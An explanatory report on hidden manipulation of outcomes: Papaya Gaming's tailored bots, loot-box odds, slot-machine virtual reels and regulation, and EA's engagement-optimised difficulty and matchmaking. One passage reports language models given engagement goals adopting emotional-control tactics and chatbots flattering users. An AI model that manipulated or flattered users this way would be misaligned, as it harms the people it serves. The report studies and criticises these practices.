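# Hidden manipulation of outcomes in games and conversational AI, and how regulators have responded

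## What counts as hidden manipulation of outcomes

Hidden outcome manipulation means changing the result a user gets from a digital product, or the probability of that result, for the operator's benefit without telling the user. Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company whose phone games let people pay to compete at solitaire or bingo for cash, did this until late 2023. It ran tournaments in which one human played only against bots, and it set the bots' scores so that the human would finish at a rank the company had chosen beforehand. This let Papaya give a win to a player on a losing streak, who would then be more likely to pay for another round.

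The facts came out because a competitor, Skillz, sued Papaya for false advertising. In an October 2025 opinion, *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd et al*, Judge Cote (2025) recorded as undisputed that Papaya had used these "tailored bots" to control results. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*, quotes the final judgment's finding that tailored bots operated in more than 630 million tournaments, about a quarter of those Papaya hosted from 2021 to 2024. More than 7.3 million people played in tournaments designed to make them win, and over half of all players played in at least one designed to make them lose. The court awarded Skillz $719 million in July 2026. In November, Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026) reported that Skillz was still trying to collect and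 that Papaya was in insolvency proceedings.

The definition has three parts, and the Papaya case shows where each gets difficult.

A practice counts as hidden manipulation of outcomes only if the operator controls the result. Papaya also ran "liquidity bots", which filled empty seats so that a tournament would close quickly. Those bots deceived players about who their opponents were, but Papaya did not use them to fix a particular player's rank, so they are at most a borderline case.

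To count as hidden manipulation, a change to outcomes must benefit the operator. Papaya argued that it made less money in sessions with bots, since bots pay no entry fees, and its experts concluded that human players had received more prize money because of the bots. Even if both claims are true, the practice could still be profitable, because an operator can lose money on one round and profit from the next ten. The benefit therefore has to be measured over a player's whole time with the operator.

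The operator must also not have told the user about the manipulation. It still counts as hidden if the user suspects it. Many of Papaya's customers did suspect bots, and the company told those who complained, more than 200 times, that it used none. Some philosophers have a stricter requirement. According to Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it. Klenk himself rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden, and gives the example of a parent who openly guilt-trips a daughter into cancelling a holiday. If Klenk is right, hidden outcome manipulation is only one kind of manipulation, and a product that openly pressures its users needs a different name and perhaps different rules.

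*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Hidden outcome manipulation requires an incentive and covertness, but not intent. It does not require harm either, because a player who receives a rigged win may enjoy it. A newer paper, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a person towards an objective that the person cannot see. In games, players usually know that the company's objective is to make money, but they do not know that it has altered their result.

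### Loot boxes, retention and randomised tests

Much of the evidence concerns loot boxes in video games. The UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, in *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), describes them as chests, presents or boxes containing random items such as armour, outfits or tools. Players can earn some of them by playing, but the contested ones cost real money, spent directly or through a virtual currency. In the department's survey of nearly 2,500 children, 45% had spent money on them. The Japanese form is called gacha, after coin-operated capsule-toy machines.

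Some loot boxes have a pity rule, which protects players from very long runs of bad luck. According to the encyclopedia entry *loot boxes*, the usual kind raises the odds of a rare item as the player buys more boxes and resets them once the item appears. Other pity rules guarantee the item after a fixed number of failures. *Gacha Game* (Gan, 2022) reports that a draw in *Genshin Impact*, which took $3 billion in its first year, costs about $2 and has a 0.6% chance of producing the desired item, with a guarantee after 90 draws. At a flat 0.6%, about 58% of players would still lack the item after spending about $180 on 90 draws, so the guarantee matters to most people who keep buying.

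A pity rule can also benefit the seller. Gan models buyers who overweight small probabilities, and so overestimate both the chance of a quick win and the chance of paying almost forever. If buyers can foresee their own behaviour, the seller earns most with a pity rule that caps this worst case. The seller earns most from constant odds with no cap if buyers can't foresee their behaviour and believe each time that this draw will be their last.

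Operators judge these designs by what players do next. Retention is the share of users who keep coming back, and churn is the share who stop. If 1,000 people install a game on Monday and 400 of them open it on Tuesday, next-day retention is 40% and churn is 60%. An engagement signal is any measure of use that the operator tunes the product to raise, such as session length, return visits, messages sent, or clicks on a thumbs-up button.

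To learn whether a change raises such a number, the operator runs a randomised test. It might give a randomly chosen half of its players an easier level after five straight losses, change nothing for the other half, and compare how many in each group return. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. A holdout group is a set of randomly chosen users who do not receive a change, often for months after everyone else has it, so that the operator can still measure its effect. An outside investigator with access to a company's test of rigged wins could use the same results to learn how those wins affected players.

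### Four cases that are easy to confuse

A game that keeps its odds fixed but unpublished can mislead buyers about their chances without changing the outcome. *Counter-Strike*, a shooting game, shows players how rare each category of item is but doesn't give precise probabilities for individual items. *Apex Legends*, another shooter, publishes odds only for whole tiers of items. The effect of mistaken beliefs on spending can be large. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 802 people traded simple lotteries online. A typical lottery paid nothing with 70% probability, 10 coins with 29% and 120 coins with 1%, for an expected value of 4.1 coins. Sellers could show those odds plainly. Depending on the treatment, they could instead merge the two prizes into a "30%" chance of "either 10 coins or 120 coins",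 or display the five best results out of 400 draws. More than 80% of the sellers' choices were deceptive, and buyers would pay up to six times the expected value, even though the experimenters had told them exactly how the flattering sample was produced. This is a serious consumer problem, but it becomes hidden outcome manipulation only when the operator secretly alters the unpublished odds.

Publishing false odds counts as hidden manipulation, for example when an operator states a 1% chance but runs the draw at 0.5%. Often the number or description was true until the operator changed the draw, as happened in *MapleStory*, a South Korean online game whose operator secretly altered the odds of paid draws. Published odds give the user a clear baseline to hold the operator to. Where no number is published, the baseline is what a reasonable customer would understand from the product's description.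 Papaya argued that its advertisements had never expressly stated that there were no bots, but Judge Cote held that a jury could still find words like "skill-based" and "players" literally false in context.

Hidden manipulation includes odds or difficulty that adapt to the individual. Papaya's tailored bots are an example, as is any game that secretly becomes easier for a player who seems about to quit. This practice is the hardest to police with published numbers, because an average can be accurate even when players get different odds. If a box pays out 1.5% of the time for new customers and 0.5% of the time for an equal number of loyal ones, a published average of 1% is accurate.

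Adaptation that the user has openly chosen is not hidden manipulation. A chess program set to play at its owner's level largely controls the result, and the company that sells it may well benefit from a happier customer, but the owner asked for it. A pity rule announced in advance is similar, since the buyer can read the rule that changes the odds. A secret pity rule is a harder case. *Hearthstone*, an American digital card game, ran one that raised players' chances and plausibly also kept them buying.

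### Why a single player can rarely tell

Suppose a box contains the wanted prize with probability 1%. The chance of at least one prize in *n* draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance on each draw, so a player who makes 100 draws has a 63.4% chance of winning at least one. If the operator secretly halves the odds to 0.5%, that chance falls to 39.4%. A single player will hardly notice the change, because even with honest odds 36.6% of players win nothing in 100 draws.

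Long streaks without a prize are not much better as a warning. If the chance of a prize is 1% per draw, a streak has to reach 299 draws before its probability falls below 5%. If the chance is actually 0.5%, only about 22% of players would go their first 299 draws without a prize, so most would not see this warning.

A more careful player could count prizes and run a statistical test. Say she accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest operator and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. The standard approximation for the number of draws is

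n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.005 × 0.995)) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)]² ≈ 1,990

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. In practice she makes 2,000 draws, expects 20 prizes if the odds are honest and 10 if they are not, and complains if she gets 12 or fewer. An honest box would produce so few about 4% of the time, and a halved one about 79% of the time. At $2 a draw, the evidence costs her $4,000.

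The calculation rests on generous assumptions, few of which hold for most real players. It assumes that the draws are independent, with no pity rule linking them, and that the operator halved the odds before the player began counting and does not change them again. It also assumes that she knows the official rate, records every result, fixes the number of draws beforehand and looks only for a reduction in the odds.

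Players who can't detect manipulation alone can pool their records. Together, 200 people with ten draws each have 2,000 draws, which is enough if the operator cut everyone's odds. But if it halved the odds for only one player in ten, the pooled rate drops only from 1% to 0.95%, and the same test needs roughly 240,000 draws. Pooling therefore doesn't solve the problem when the operator adjusts odds for individual players.

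The operator, by contrast, can easily collect enough data. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a rise in next-day retention from 40% to 41%, using a conventional two-sided 5% test, it needs about 38,000 players in each group. A popular game can find that many in a day at almost no cost.

### Manipulation that someone writes and manipulation that software finds

Papaya's staff decided that certain players should finish at certain ranks, wrote software to make that happen, and described it in internal documents. An optimiser, meaning software that adjusts a system's behaviour step by step to raise a chosen number, can produce similar conduct without anyone deciding on it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a video recommender tuned for engagement, which might steer people into long series because viewers who have already spent hours on one tend to carry on. They add that an incentive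 to manipulate does not guarantee manipulation, since a system may lack the data or the capacity to find a way to do it. *CogManip* (2026) describes a mixed case, in which people set the goal and the model supplied the method. The experimenters gave language models goals such as prolonging a conversation or making the user more dependent, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, shifted towards tactics of emotional control. It can also be unclear whether anyone chose a chatbot's tactics when its reward signal, the number that training pushes its behaviour to increase, draws on users' reactions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users took a chatbot's flattery for a deliberate business decision, while some thought it had learned the habit from its users. The difference matters legally because many rules depend on intent, and *Manipulation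 and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for it, including the designer's aims, the product's purpose and its foreseeable effects. The three-part definition applies without settling the question of intent, but the concealment in its last part can take different forms. Papaya knew what it was hiding, but a company whose optimiser has found a manipulative tactic may not have told users about it because the company never checked for one.

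## Gambling machines and the rule that outcomes must be random, 1980s to 2000s

On a mechanical slot machine, the reels determine the result. Each reel can stop in a fixed number of places, and a player who watches it spin can roughly estimate how often each symbol should come up. A machine with three reels of 22 stops each has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 possible results. If each reel has one jackpot symbol, all three line up once in 10,648 plays on average. To offer a prize too large to pay that often, a manufacturer had to add reels or make them bigger.

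Inge Telnaes, an inventor in Reno, Nevada, removed this limit by having a computer choose the result and the reels only display it. In his patent, *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator* (Telnaes, 1984), he wrote that players distrust big machines with many reels, and that this attitude may matter more than the published odds. He therefore wanted a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has", within the legal limits.

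### How a virtual reel works

The design uses a list of numbers called a virtual reel. Suppose the physical reel has 22 stops and the virtual reel has 64 numbers. The designer assigns each number to one of the stops. The stop with the jackpot symbol might get one number, while the other 21 stops share the remaining 63. When the player pulls the handle, a random number generator picks one of the 64 numbers for each reel, and the computer halts the reel at the stop assigned to that number.

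Every number is equally likely, so the jackpot symbol lands on the payline, the line where symbols count, once in 64 spins on average. The chance of three jackpots is 1 in 64 × 64 × 64, or 1 in 262,144. The player sees reels that suggest 1 in 10,648, so the true odds are about 25 times worse than they look. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, lists a game with these odds. Changing the odds requires only a new list. In Telnaes's example, cherries occupy two of a reel's 22 stops, which suggests a 9.1% chance, but the computer assigns them three numbers out of 44, so the actual chance is 6.8%.

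The designer can also influence what players see when they lose, because the machine's window shows the symbols just above and below the payline. If the jackpot symbol gets one number and the blank stops on either side of it get five each, the jackpot symbol appears just off the payline, on average, ten times for every time it lands on it. Harrigan calls this clustering, and describes a real 72-number reel that also gives five numbers to the blank on each side.

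| | 22 stops, all equally likely | 64 numbers, clustered blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol on the payline, one reel | 1 in 22 | 1 in 64 |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below, one reel | 2 in 22 | 10 in 64 |
| Three jackpot symbols on the payline | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 262,144 |
| Three jackpot symbols somewhere in the window | 1 in 394 | 1 in 197 |

Players of the clustered machine see three jackpot symbols in the window twice as often but win the jackpot about one twenty-fifth as often. A commercial reel that Harrigan reproduces shows how this can hide the odds. Its best symbol, the Double 7, fills two of the 22 stops but is assigned only two of the 64 numbers, while the four blanks next to those stops have 16 between them. A Double 7 is therefore visible on 28% of spins, close to the 27% on an evenly weighted reel, but it lands on the payline only about a third as often.

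These machines mislead players about their chances, but the odds are the same for everyone and do not change with how anyone plays. They are closer to a loot box with unpublished odds than to Papaya's rigged tournaments.

### Nevada's approval of virtual reels in 1983

Nevada's Gaming Control Board, the agency that examines gambling machines, held hearings on virtual reels in 1983. The casino company Elsinore had been testing 44 nickel machines at the Four Queens in Las Vegas, each with 88-position virtual reels and a $2,500 jackpot. Its president, Bob Maxey, argued that some customers come to Nevada for a chance at a large prize, which physical reels could not offer on a nickel machine.

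According to the transcripts Harrigan studied, other companies objected. Colin Foster of Casino Electronics said he had told his mother-in-law to play one of the machines because he thought the casino had offered such a big prize by mistake. The manufacturer Bally wrote that a reel showing four sevens but playing as if it had one would mislead the player. Raymond Pike, a lawyer for its competitor International Game Technology (IGT), worried about extra jackpot symbols above and below the payline, which he called "false advertising". Bally and IGT both added that they would want to make such machines if the board allowed it. Bally originally owned the Telnaes patent, and IGT later acquired it and licensed it to others.

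The board unanimously approved virtual reels. One member, Hyte, said there might be a "perception problem" but not necessarily a deception. He was reassured that Elsinore's machines showed symbols around the payline in normal proportions, and he thought video gambling machines already misled players more. Hyte also opposed posting the odds because he thought it would take away the mystery and excitement. He believed the board could protect players by controlling machines in the approval process.

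The argument about large jackpots was strong, but it did not explain how manufacturers later used the design. Harrigan found the top prizes for four later games, and none paid more than 1,000 credits on a one-credit bet. A machine could offer that prize at odds of 1 in 10,648, at a cost of about 9% of the money wagered. At odds of 1 in 262,144, the prize costs about 0.4%, which leaves far more for smaller prizes or for the casino.

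### The Universal case

Universal, a Japanese manufacturer, created near misses on the payline itself. Its machines first determined at random whether the player had won. If the player had lost, the software chose a losing combination to display from a table, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline. The Los Angeles Times (1988) described another version, in which a player who had bet on two lines of a five-line machine could see a jackpot on one of the other three. This tempted players to bet more. Universal then had about 15,000 of the roughly 100,000 machines in Nevada.

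Universal's lawyer, Frank Schreck, said in an interview that its machines were no less random than others, and accused IGT of turning the dispute into "a Japanese issue". At the hearing he argued that competitors also used near misses, but placed them above and below the payline. Pike, again speaking for IGT, admitted that its machines used "subliminal inducements" around the payline. "But we haven't toyed with the pay line," he said.

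The Nevada Gaming Commission, which decides such cases, voted 4 to 1 against Universal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. Universal's machines made up nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 at the time. The commission gave the company until the end of 1989 to alter them and let casinos keep running the unaltered ones in the meantime. The dissenter, Robert Peccole, thought Universal's computers were the future, and objected that the commission was declaring the machines illegal while letting the public play them for months.

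Ed Allen, who headed the board's electronics staff, gave the best argument for treating the payline differently. He said a sophisticated player should be able to estimate the odds by counting symbols on the payline over many spins. This works on a machine with virtual reels, even if the player never sees a jackpot. In 640 spins of the 64-number machine, the jackpot symbol should land on each reel's payline about ten times, which gives jackpot odds of (10 ÷ 640)³, or 1 in 262,144. On Universal's machines, the same count would mislead the player. For example, if the table of losing combinations tripled how often the jackpot symbol appeared on each reel, the player would overestimate the chance of a jackpot 27-fold.

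Allen's test protects only people who record hundreds of spins, and clustering still gives everyone else a false impression. The board's lawyer also defended clustering, mistakenly telling the commission that manufacturers had at first needed near misses above and below the payline "to increase the probability of a jackpot". Harrigan points out that virtual reels do not require them, since a designer can lengthen a virtual reel without putting extra blanks next to the best symbols.

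After the case, Nevada banned any "variable secondary decision" that affects the result shown to the player, but did not ban clustering. A 2007 draft standard in Ontario took the same approach, allowing jackpot symbols to appear next to the payline up to 12 times, on average, for each time they landed on it. Australia and New Zealand went further and prohibited displays that improperly indicate a near miss. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technology Division Technical Policies* (2012) capped the combined weight of the losing symbols beside a top symbol at 12 times the top symbol's weight. That cap would have permitted the ten-to-one reel in the table above.

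### Do near misses and disguised losses keep people playing?

Manufacturers clearly thought that near misses helped them, since Pike told the 1983 hearing that they were a competitive advantage. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had suggested in 1953 that, because three bars pay a jackpot, players come to find two bars rewarding as well, and that this reward costs the owner nothing.

The experiments that Harrigan reviews, up to 2006, had mixed results on whether near misses make people play longer. Most of them used a different kind of near miss, in which the first two reels show a winning symbol and the third does not. Strickland and Grote found in 1967 that people played significantly longer after such near misses, but Reid did not find this in a similar study in 1986. In 2003 Cote, Caron and colleagues found longer play on real video lottery terminals. Ghezzi, Wilson and Porter then ran three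 experiments on simulated slot machines and concluded that the effect was elusive or overstated. Their null results are not decisive, since participants played for points rather than money and, in two of the experiments, won 40% of the time, far more often than on a real slot machine.

The effect may depend on how common near misses are. In a roulette experiment by Chantal and Vallerand, people persisted longer when 30% of results were near misses, but 45% had no more effect than none. Reid had predicted something like this, comparing too many near misses to crying wolf. The studies make it plausible that a moderate number of near misses prolongs play, but they do not show how much clustering increases gambling.

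Machines with many paylines can also present a loss as a win. A player might bet one credit on each of 20 lines and win five credits on one of them. The machine flashes and plays its winning music, although the player has lost 15 credits. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. The draw is random and the payout is correct, so a rule about randomness does not prevent it. Nevada requires machines to display the credits wagered and the credits won, so players can calculate their net loss. Great Britain went further for online slots in 2021 and banned celebratory sounds and images when the return is no more than the stake.

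### What the rules require now

Nevada still relies mainly on prohibiting certain designs and inspecting machines. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), only chance, skill or a mixture of the two may determine the outcome, and every possible outcome must be available each time a player bets. A machine must not change any of its functions in response to its actual hold, the share of the money bet that it has kept. This rules out compensated machines, which pay out less after a run of high payouts and more after a run of low ones to keep the return near a target.

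The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) specify how to test randomness, mainly with a chi-squared test that compares how often each result occurs with how often it should. A machine with a physical source of random numbers must run this test on its latest 10,000 outcomes and shut down after two failures in a row. At the required 95% confidence level, a sound machine fails a single test about one time in 20 and two independent tests about one time in 400. A clustered virtual reel passes easily because the test compares its results with the programmed odds, not the odds the visible reel suggests.

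Each bet must have a theoretical return of at least 75%. Nevada's slot machines returned an average of 92.85% in 2025, according to ArcaMax, which cites a University of Nevada, Las Vegas report, so this minimum matters little in practice. A machine must show the odds of its top prize only if they are worse than 100 million to one, so it need not show odds of 1 in 262,144. It must not use words like "due" or "overdue", which suggest that a win is more likely than it is.

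Regulators enforce these rules through inspection. A manufacturer cannot supply a new machine without approval or an authorised field test. The board may require two working models, take them apart and destroy components, at the manufacturer's expense. The manufacturer must then certify, under penalty of perjury, that the laboratory's account of how the machine works is correct. Later changes that affect play also need approval, and each machine must check at startup that its software matches the approved version. Vixio's *Nevada Regulator Clarifies Need For Gaming Device Field Tests* reports that the board now presumes field tests unnecessary for devices already approved in comparable jurisdictions, though laboratory certification remains compulsory. Most later rules for loot boxes require companies to publish the odds but do not provide for anyone to examine the software beforehand.

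Nevada does allow some personalisation. A machine may choose which games to offer a customer based on an "identifier", such as how often they gamble, how much they spend or how skilled they are. The minimum standards do not require those games to return the same share of bets, so a casino could apparently offer its most frequent customers less generous ones. This would leave evidence, because the system must record each identifier it assigns and the reason, and keep the record for at least 30 days. Papaya's tailored bots, by comparison, became known through a competitor's lawsuit.

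Great Britain's Gambling Commission bans adaptation in online games more directly. Its technical standards require the chance of each outcome to stay the same on every play, unless the game's rules provide otherwise, and approved laboratories test games before release. Britain sets no minimum return, but operators must inform players of their chances of winning. It has long been more lenient with fruit machines in pubs, which may be compensated, meaning that they adjust the chance of winning based on past payouts, if they carry a notice disclosing this.

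Nevada's ban on adaptation used to be broader. The old text, reprinted in the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14* (2015), prohibited any detectable dependence on previous outcomes, the amount wagered or a player's style of play. The current minimum standards contain neither that clause nor the ban on secondary decisions that followed the Universal case. The 2015 draft, written partly to accommodate games of skill, instead let the odds change between games in a session if the machine prominently notified the player. A draft from the Nevada Gaming Control Board (2025) deleted that provision too, and the 2026 regulation does not include it. The technical standards now let the odds change during a session if the rules of play explain what changes and when. Nevada still forbids a machine to adjust itself based on its actual hold, but it appears to permit an announced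 rule that raises a player's odds after a run of losses, like the pity rule in a loot box.

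## Games that adjust difficulty and opponents to keep players, 2005 to 2024

Nevada bars slot machines from changing how they work based on the share of bets they have kept. Video games face no such rule, and some change in response to the person playing. Dynamic difficulty adjustment makes a game easier or harder for a particular player during play. Engagement-optimised matchmaking picks opponents to make players less likely to quit. Both techniques alter a player's chance of winning, and players are usually not told.

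Early arguments for adjusting difficulty focused on making games more enjoyable. The game designer Robin Hunicke argued for the practice in her 2005 paper, *The Case for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*. Her system, Hamlet, ran on the engine of the shooting game *Half-Life*. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes Hamlet as drawing on the psychological idea of flow, the absorption people feel when a challenge matches their skill. Hamlet predicted when a player was about to run short of supplies and adjusted the game to prevent this. For example, a player low on ammunition might find some in the next room.

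Xue and colleagues at Electronic Arts (EA), a large American games publisher, objected that systems like Hamlet relieve players' frustration in the moment without calculating how easy the game should be to keep them playing in the long run. Their system maximised the number of rounds a player would play before quitting or finishing the game.

### Difficulty as an optimisation problem

The method applies to games in which a player must win each level to reach the next. It describes a player's position by two numbers, the level *k* and the attempt *t*, so someone trying level 12 for the third time is at position (12, 3). Each position has a chance of winning, *w*. It also has two quitting rates: *c*W is the share of players who quit after winning there, and *c*L is the share who quit after losing. Three things can then happen:

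- The player wins and moves to the first attempt at the next level, with probability *w*(1 − *c*W).
- The player loses and tries again, with probability (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*L).
- The player quits, with probability *w* × *c*W + (1 − *w*) × *c*L.

EA estimated the quitting rates from past players, counting anyone who stayed away for seven days as having quit. The method assumes that these rates do not depend on *w*, meaning that a player who loses on a hard board is as likely to quit as one who loses on an easy board.

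Let *R*(*k*, *t*) be the number of rounds a player at a given position can expect to play, including the current one. Then

*R*(*k*, *t*) = 1 + *w*(1 − *c*W) × *R*(*k*+1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*L) × *R*(*k*, *t*+1).

(In the term for winning, the published equation has *t* where this one has 1, but in the paper's graph a player who wins moves to the first attempt at the next level.) The company controls *w*, within limits set by the game's design, and chooses it at every position to maximize *R*(1, 1).

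Trying every combination of difficulties would take far too long, so Xue and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the game. A player who has finished the game has no rounds left, so *R* is zero there. From there, the software can calculate the best difficulty for the last level, then for the level before it, and so on back to the start. To keep the graph finite, the system stopped at the 30th attempt at any level and set *R* to one at that point.

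Because *R* is linear in *w*, the best choice of *w* is at one end of the permitted range, unless the two ends tie. The software compares the expected number of rounds after a win, (1 − *c*W) × *R*(*k*+1, 1), with the expected number after a loss, (1 − *c*L) × *R*(*k*, *t*+1). It makes the round as easy as the range permits if the number is higher after a win, and as hard as the range permits if it is higher after a loss.

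A game with two levels shows the effect. Suppose the company can set the chance of winning anywhere from 15% to 75%, and that 2% of players quit after a win, 10% after a first loss and 40% after a second. The calculation stops at the third attempt, which counts as one round.

| Position, in order of calculation | Rounds expected after a win | Rounds expected after a loss | Best chance of winning | Total expected rounds |
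|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, second attempt | 0 | 0.60 | 15% | 1.51 |
| Level 2, first attempt | 0 | 1.36 | 15% | 2.16 |
| Level 1, second attempt | 2.11 | 0.60 | 75% | 2.73 |
| Level 1, first attempt | 2.11 | 2.46 | 15% | 3.41 |

The policy that gets the most rounds of play gives a new player a board that they will probably lose, followed by one that they will probably win. Few players quit after one loss, and retrying adds a round. So many quit after a second loss that the company gets more play by making the second board easier. The policy yields 3.41 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 if every board has a 45% chance of winning and 2.39 if every board is as easy as possible.

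An early loss increases total play only because this game is so short. If a player who beat level 1 could expect 50 more rounds instead of about two, losing 10% of players after the first attempt would reduce total play by far more than the extra round added. The software would then assign the easiest board on both attempts. On the last level, it always assigns the hardest board because a winner has nothing left to play. The method therefore helps a struggling player only when doing so increases play.

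### The test in a live game

EA applied the method to several mobile games. Xue and colleagues report on one with more than 200 levels, in which players swap coloured pieces to line up three or more of the same colour. They first found that, between levels 21 and 80, the number of remaining players dropped steeply wherever the difficulty jumped.

They also needed a way to change the difficulty without players noticing. Lowering a level's target score would have been easy to spot on a second attempt, and they thought it would spoil the player's sense of accomplishment. Instead they used the random seed, a number from 0 to 99 that sets the starting layout of the pieces. On one level, players won 75% of the time with the easiest seed and 15% with the hardest. The system picked at random among the five seeds closest to the target win rate, so that players would not keep seeing the same board.

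In the trial, players received either adjusted boards or ordinary ones, which used all the seeds at random. EA raised the share of players with adjusted boards from 10% to 40% and then 70% over about six months. These players completed 4.4% to 7.9% more rounds a day than players with ordinary boards, depending on the phase and the type of phone, and spent 4.4% to 9.0% more time playing. Revenue from in-game purchases did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Xue and colleagues thought this was because the players the system kept from quitting were unlikely to spend money anyway.

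The comparison is good evidence that hidden adjustment increased play, but weaker evidence that players enjoyed the game more, because the trial measured only rounds, minutes and revenue. More rounds don't necessarily mean more enjoyment, since someone who loses four times before winning plays more rounds than someone who wins at once.

### Choosing opponents to reduce quitting

When people play each other, a company can change a player's chance of winning by choosing the opponent. Most matchmaking systems try to pair players of similar skill. In *EOMM* (2017), Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, largely the same EA team, argued that evenly matched games do not always keep the most people playing.

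They started with data from a popular one-on-one EA game in which matches can end in a draw. About 2.7% of players whose last three results were loss, loss, win stopped playing for at least a week. The figure was 5.1% after three losses, 4.9% after two wins followed by a loss, and 3.7% after three wins, which was higher than after three draws.

The method treats everyone waiting for a match as a point on a graph and draws a line between every two players. Each line carries a number, the combined risk that the two will quit if they play each other. To calculate it, the software takes each possible result, adds the two players' quitting risks after that result, and weights the sum by how likely the result is:

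combined risk = Σ P(result) × [risk to player A after the result + risk to player B after the result].

The software uses skill ratings to estimate the probability of each match result, and players' recent histories to estimate the risk that they will quit afterward. It then pairs everyone to minimize the total risk. There are more than 10⁷⁸ ways to pair 100 waiting players, but mathematicians have known efficient methods for finding the best pairing since the 1960s.

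An example with four players shows how it works. Ana and Ben are strong players who have each lost their last two matches. Cal and Dee are weaker players who have each won their last two. In this example, there are no draws, equal players each win half the time, and a strong player beats a weak one 90% of the time. By EA's figures, Ana and Ben each have a 2.7% risk of quitting after a win and a 5.1% risk after a loss. For Cal and Dee, the risks are 3.7% and 4.9%.

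| Pairing | Risk for Ana and Ben, each | Risk for Cal and Dee, each | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben and Cal–Dee | 3.90% | 4.30% | 16.40% |
| Ana–Cal and Ben–Dee | 2.94% | 4.78% | 15.44% |
| Ana–Dee and Ben–Cal | 2.94% | 4.78% | 15.44% |

The fair pairing is the worst of the three for keeping players. A win lowers Ana's risk of quitting by 2.4 percentage points but Cal's by only 1.2, so the company keeps more players if Ana beats Cal. Cal could still win, but his chance has fallen from 50% to 10% because of Ana's losing streak, which he doesn't know about.

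Chen and colleagues also analyzed the case where a player's risk of quitting depends only on the next result and evenly matched players draw more often. They proved that pairing by skill is then the best policy for keeping players if two draws lose fewer players than a win and a loss, and the worst if two draws lose more. The proof has little bearing on the game they studied, where about 20% of matches ended in draws however unequal the players were. If draws are equally common in every match and only the next result matters, every pairing has the same total risk of players quitting. The possible gains in that game came from differences between players' histories, as with Ana and Cal.

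To estimate these gains, Chen and colleagues simulated matches using data on 36.9 million real ones. Their model predicted whether a player would start another match within eight hours, based partly on the player's last ten matches. Their method kept 0.3% to 0.9% more players than pairing by skill did when 200 to 500 were waiting, but slightly fewer when only 100 were. They calculated that an average gain of 0.7% would compound to 15% over 20 matches.

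These numbers are much less reliable than those from the live test of difficulty. The simulated players quit according to the same model that the matchmaker used to choose their opponents, so the simulation could not show whether the method misjudges real people. The 15% figure is also based on the assumption that every match brings the same gain. In the example, though, Cal and Dee will probably start their next match having just lost, and a matchmaker that looks only one match ahead ignores this. Chen and colleagues noted that a company could use a different objective, such as time in the game or spending.

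### Policies that look beyond the next match

*Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) addressed the problem of looking only one match ahead by modelling a population in which every match changes who is close to quitting. In the simplest version of the model, players have one of two skill levels and quit only after a losing streak. The best policy takes the strong players who are one loss away from quitting and matches as many of them as possible with weak players who are not at risk. If there are too many weak players, it also sacrifices some of the weak players who are at risk.

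A matchmaking policy designed to keep players has to weigh how many it can keep now against how many it will put at risk of quitting later. Suppose players quit after two losses in a row and a strong player always beats a weak one. Two strong players who have each just lost are waiting for a match, along with two weak players who have each just won. If the strong players meet each other, one of them loses again and quits. If each meets a weak player instead, nobody quits, but both weak players will quit if they lose their next match.

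The study also covers games that sell advantages. When most players are weak, these sales can keep more people playing by changing the mix of effective skill, and some weak players who pay nothing may even be better off. Better matchmaking can also reduce the need for bots. In a case study using data from an online chess platform, the 2022 version estimated that it would cut the share of bots by 15%, while the journal version, *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, estimated 3%. Both estimated that the best policy would raise engagement by 4% to 6% compared with pairing by skill.

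INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) reports that the data covered 5.4 million matches on Lichess and quotes Lei as saying that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing". The gains are again estimates from a model. *EnMatch*, a 2024 system from researchers at the Chinese company NetEase, is intended to keep matches fair while raising engagement.

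In 2024 Activision, the publisher of the shooting series *Call of Duty*, published an account of its matchmaking that included a test in real matches. For some players, it gave skill less weight when forming matches. More players quit during matches, and all but roughly the most skilled tenth came back less often. This suggests that, in a team shooting game, skill-based matching retains most players better than looser matching does. The test doesn't show how *Call of Duty* would fare under a system like EA's, which would depart from equal skill only where it predicted a benefit. Activision also said that players' spending does not affect whom they are matched with.

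### Does an easier game bring in more money?

The best experiment on spending comes from another company's game, which worked much like EA's. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) followed about 330,000 players over 12 weeks. The game was free, but players could buy coins with real money and spend them on extra lives, "extras" that made a level easier, or passing a gate. From level 40, a gate every 20 levels made players wait five days unless they paid the equivalent of about $1.

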